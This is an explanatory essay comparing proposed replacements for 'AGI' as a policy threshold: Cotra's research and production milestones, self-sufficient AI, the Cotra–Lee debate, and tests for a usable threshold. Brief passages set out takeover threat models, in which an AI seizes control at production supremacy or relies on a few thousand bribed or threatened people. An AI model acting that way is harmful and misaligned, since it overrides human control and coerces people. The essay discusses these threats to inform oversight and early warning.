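Ajeya Cotra proposes milestones that depend on what would happen if people stopped working. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she warns that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 per cent of its pace. The 25 per cent was arbitrary, so she looked for more natural points on the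 same scale:

- Adequacy: without people, output falls by less than 100 per cent for the first time. AI can keep the work going, however badly.
- Parity: removing the AI reduces output more than removing the people does.
- Supremacy: removing the people increases output.

Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors make farmers vastly more productive, but if people stopped farming, the tractors would stand still. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person on a computer's team can only slow it down.

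Here is an invented AI lab at four stages, with its yearly progress measured in arbitrary units:

| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone | Effect of removing people | Effect of removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 50 | −100% | −50% |
| Adequacy | 150 | 3 | 50 | −98% | −67% |
| Parity | 300 | 60 | 50 | −80% | −83% |
| Supremacy | 2,000 | 2,100 | 50 | +5% | −98% |

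The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent, because people and AI make each other more productive. At parity, the lab would still lose four fifths of its output without people, and people may remain much better than AI at many parts of the job. The name "parity" is therefore misleading if it suggests that AI can do whatever a researcher can.

The lab could also reach parity without any improvement in AI. If its researchers forgot how to work without AI, so that people alone produced 2 units a year instead of 50, the lab would reach parity at the adequacy stage. Its greater dependence on AI would be worth knowing about, but it wouldn't mean that an intelligence explosion was any closer.

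Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI, including chip factories and power plants. She expects these two fields to set the pace for all the others. Together they give six milestones:

| Milestone | If people stopped this work | Cotra's rough timing |
|---|---|---|
| Research adequacy | AI research would barely continue | Within a couple of years, or already here |
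| Research parity | Research would slow, but less than if the AI stopped | About two years after adequacy |
| Research supremacy | Research would speed up | Within another year |
| Production adequacy | AI could barely maintain and build its own hardware | After research supremacy |
| Production parity | Production would fall, but less than if the AI stopped | Later, as AI and robots spread |
| Production supremacy | Production would rise | Later still |

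Counted from 2026, Cotra's intervals put research parity around 2030 and research supremacy around 2031. The AI Futures Project expects faster progress, with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That milestone is close to research parity, although its name might suggest supremacy.

At research parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, which Cotra warns would massively accelerate progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that better software could arrive too fast for society to adapt. Production supremacy is a more extreme milestone, by which point Cotra thinks AI would beat people at practically any physical task with a measurable result, and every country would depend on an automated military. AI systems that wanted to take over could do so easily.

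Adequacy is the hardest of these milestones to observe, because no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it. Cotra suspects that current agents would get stuck within weeks, but she isn't sure. Epoch AI's October 2026 test, in which the better model made modest progress without human help, is a small piece of evidence. More experiments like this, on many problems and over longer periods, could help companies estimate how much research AI would produce without people, while their staff kept working.

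### AI that needs nobody

Early in 2026, Cotra proposed a single milestone that is easier to picture. In Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems that, with their chips, power supply and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every person suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, make it into chips and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran out. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

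This milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A highly capable model would not be self-sufficient if power plants still needed human repair crews. Cotra considers this dependence a strength, because she expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own work within a couple of years of when they first could. The definition also reveals a real disagreement about the future between her and anyone who expects a longer delay.

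Self-sufficiency also matters for extinction risk, because an AI that killed everybody before it could maintain itself would soon lose power and stop running. But AI could take over much earlier and force people to do the remaining work, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before trying to keep AI under control.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate for Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gave very different forecasts. Lee thinks Cotra is far too optimistic about the technology. His median for when AI will no longer need humans was 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

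His main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. He had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and predicted that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company that made them had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Ten years before the debate, Waymo's self-driving software already handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, but the remaining cases took far longer than people expected.

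Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go because they lack the dexterity of a human hand and can't heal. He imagines one whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and that poor brains limit them more than poor bodies. She suggests that if production doubled every year, we should extrapolate from that trend.

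Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their production annually. If the robots don't wear out, the total passes 1 million in year 7 and 100 million in year 14. If each lasts only a week, the number working at any time is about 1/52 of annual production, which reaches 100 million around year 20. The short lifespan would therefore delay that milestone by only about six years, provided the doubling continued. Lee's stronger point is that it wouldn't continue, because few employers would buy a robot that broke every week when a cheaper machine, bolted to the floor, could do 90 per cent of the task and a person nearby could do the rest.

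Lee also doubts that AI would have the necessary knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of that unwritten knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and she expects AI to become good at learning by trial and error. Her answer is plausible for chip factories, where a shortage of skilled workers holds back valuable production, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers whose work few people have a strong reason to automate.

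As well as the final milestone, Cotra would like researchers to map the whole production chain and estimate how many people AI still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI attempting a takeover might get by with people it had bribed or threatened. Lee thinks such a small workforce is unrealistic, because people have to be on site for work as varied as running a mine in Chile and fixing a broken cable in a crawl space. The count would at least let them compare their views every year, whereas the original question might not be answered until 2076.

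### Four tests for a threshold

Toner includes self-sufficient AI in her own list of replacements for "AGI". Each milestone on the list comes with the change that she thinks it could cause:

- Full automation of AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses that never reverse.
- Self-sufficient AI could do without humans.
- AI that is conscious, or deserves moral consideration for another reason, should change how people treat it.

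Naming the consequence makes disagreement easier to find. But "as adaptable as people" is close to Chollet's definition of AGI, so people could still argue about whether Astra qualified, as they can under his.

A usable threshold should be visible early enough to act on and clearly connected to a harm. It should be hard for interested parties to manipulate, and someone should know what to do when it is crossed. The table compares the main proposals, old and new, on these four criteria.

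| Threshold | Visible in time? | Tied to a danger? | Hard to game? | Useful for a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI verified by a panel | After a declaration | No | Partly: both companies had money at stake | Yes, for contract payments |
| OpenAI's promise to step aside | Yes, if its forecast is right | Yes, an unsafe race | No, OpenAI judges | Yes, but drastic |
| Any precursor trait | Some may already exist | Yes | Partly: the wording is loose | Too blunt |
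| Separate company thresholds | Usually, through tests | Yes | Only with outside testers | Yes |
| Perplexity limit | Yes | Weakly | No | Not until someone sets a number |
| Research parity | Only through estimates | Yes, an intelligence explosion | Partly: companies hold the data | Yes, for oversight of AI research |
| Number of people AI needs | Yes, if someone maps it | Yes, takeover and extinction | Fairly | Yes, as an early warning |
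| AI as adaptable as people | Disputed | Yes, permanent job loss | Partly | Yes, for welfare and tax policy |
| Conscious AI | No agreed test exists | Yes, mistreatment of AI | No: training can change what a model says about itself | Yes, but under deep uncertainty |

No row passes every test easily. Separate company thresholds come closest for dangers that a model can cause soon, such as cyberattacks, and they would be much more trustworthy if outsiders tested the models. Cotra's milestones are better for dangers that come from AI speeding up its own development, since a list of weapons skills could miss those. The most vivid examples, such as Toner's mention of civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, do worst. Nobody could miss or fake that growth, but people would need to make their important decisions long before it happened.

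Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still a useful word for AI far beyond today's because such AI remains so distant. But the word may already be becoming as ambiguous as "AGI". The Sanders bill defines it to include systems that only match people, and those systems may not be distant.

### Whether the new milestones will blur too

The proposed replacements could also become less useful as AI approaches them. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to forecast when AI will be able to change civilisation dramatically. His examples include AI being able to take over and AI having left half of all people permanently unable to find work. In an online exchange about his forecasts, a reader objected that these examples are very different and that each is vague. People may argue for years about whether AI could take over, just as they have argued about AGI, and it is hard to tell permanent unemployment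 from ordinary unemployment.

This has already begun to happen to Cotra's milestones. She can't tell whether AI research has reached adequacy, and she expects a period when nobody will be sure whether AI is self-sufficient, because a few people will still do odd jobs throughout the production chain and it won't be clear how replaceable they are.

Ord accepted that his threshold was vague but didn't think a precise one would serve the same purpose. He wants to know how long people have to solve alignment or pause AI development. A precise question, such as when AI could do 99 per cent of today's fully remote jobs, would require another forecast to connect the answer to that deadline. The last 1 per cent might also consist of jobs reserved for humans for legal or personal reasons, so forecasters could spend most of their effort on a detail unrelated to the danger.

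His reply is a good defence of using vague milestones for planning, but it doesn't help somebody who has to enforce a rule. A researcher choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one can tolerate a date that is uncertain by a year, whereas a prosecutor has to show that a particular model was illegal on the day a company trained it.

Legislators could use both kinds of threshold for different purposes. They might name research parity as the danger, then require companies to admit outside inspectors once AI had measurably sped up their research by, say, 50 per cent. That figure would be arbitrary, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that people would dispute the measurement. An inspection six months too early would be a nuisance to the company, but a ban based on the same figure could shut it down by mistake, so a ban would need much stronger evidence.
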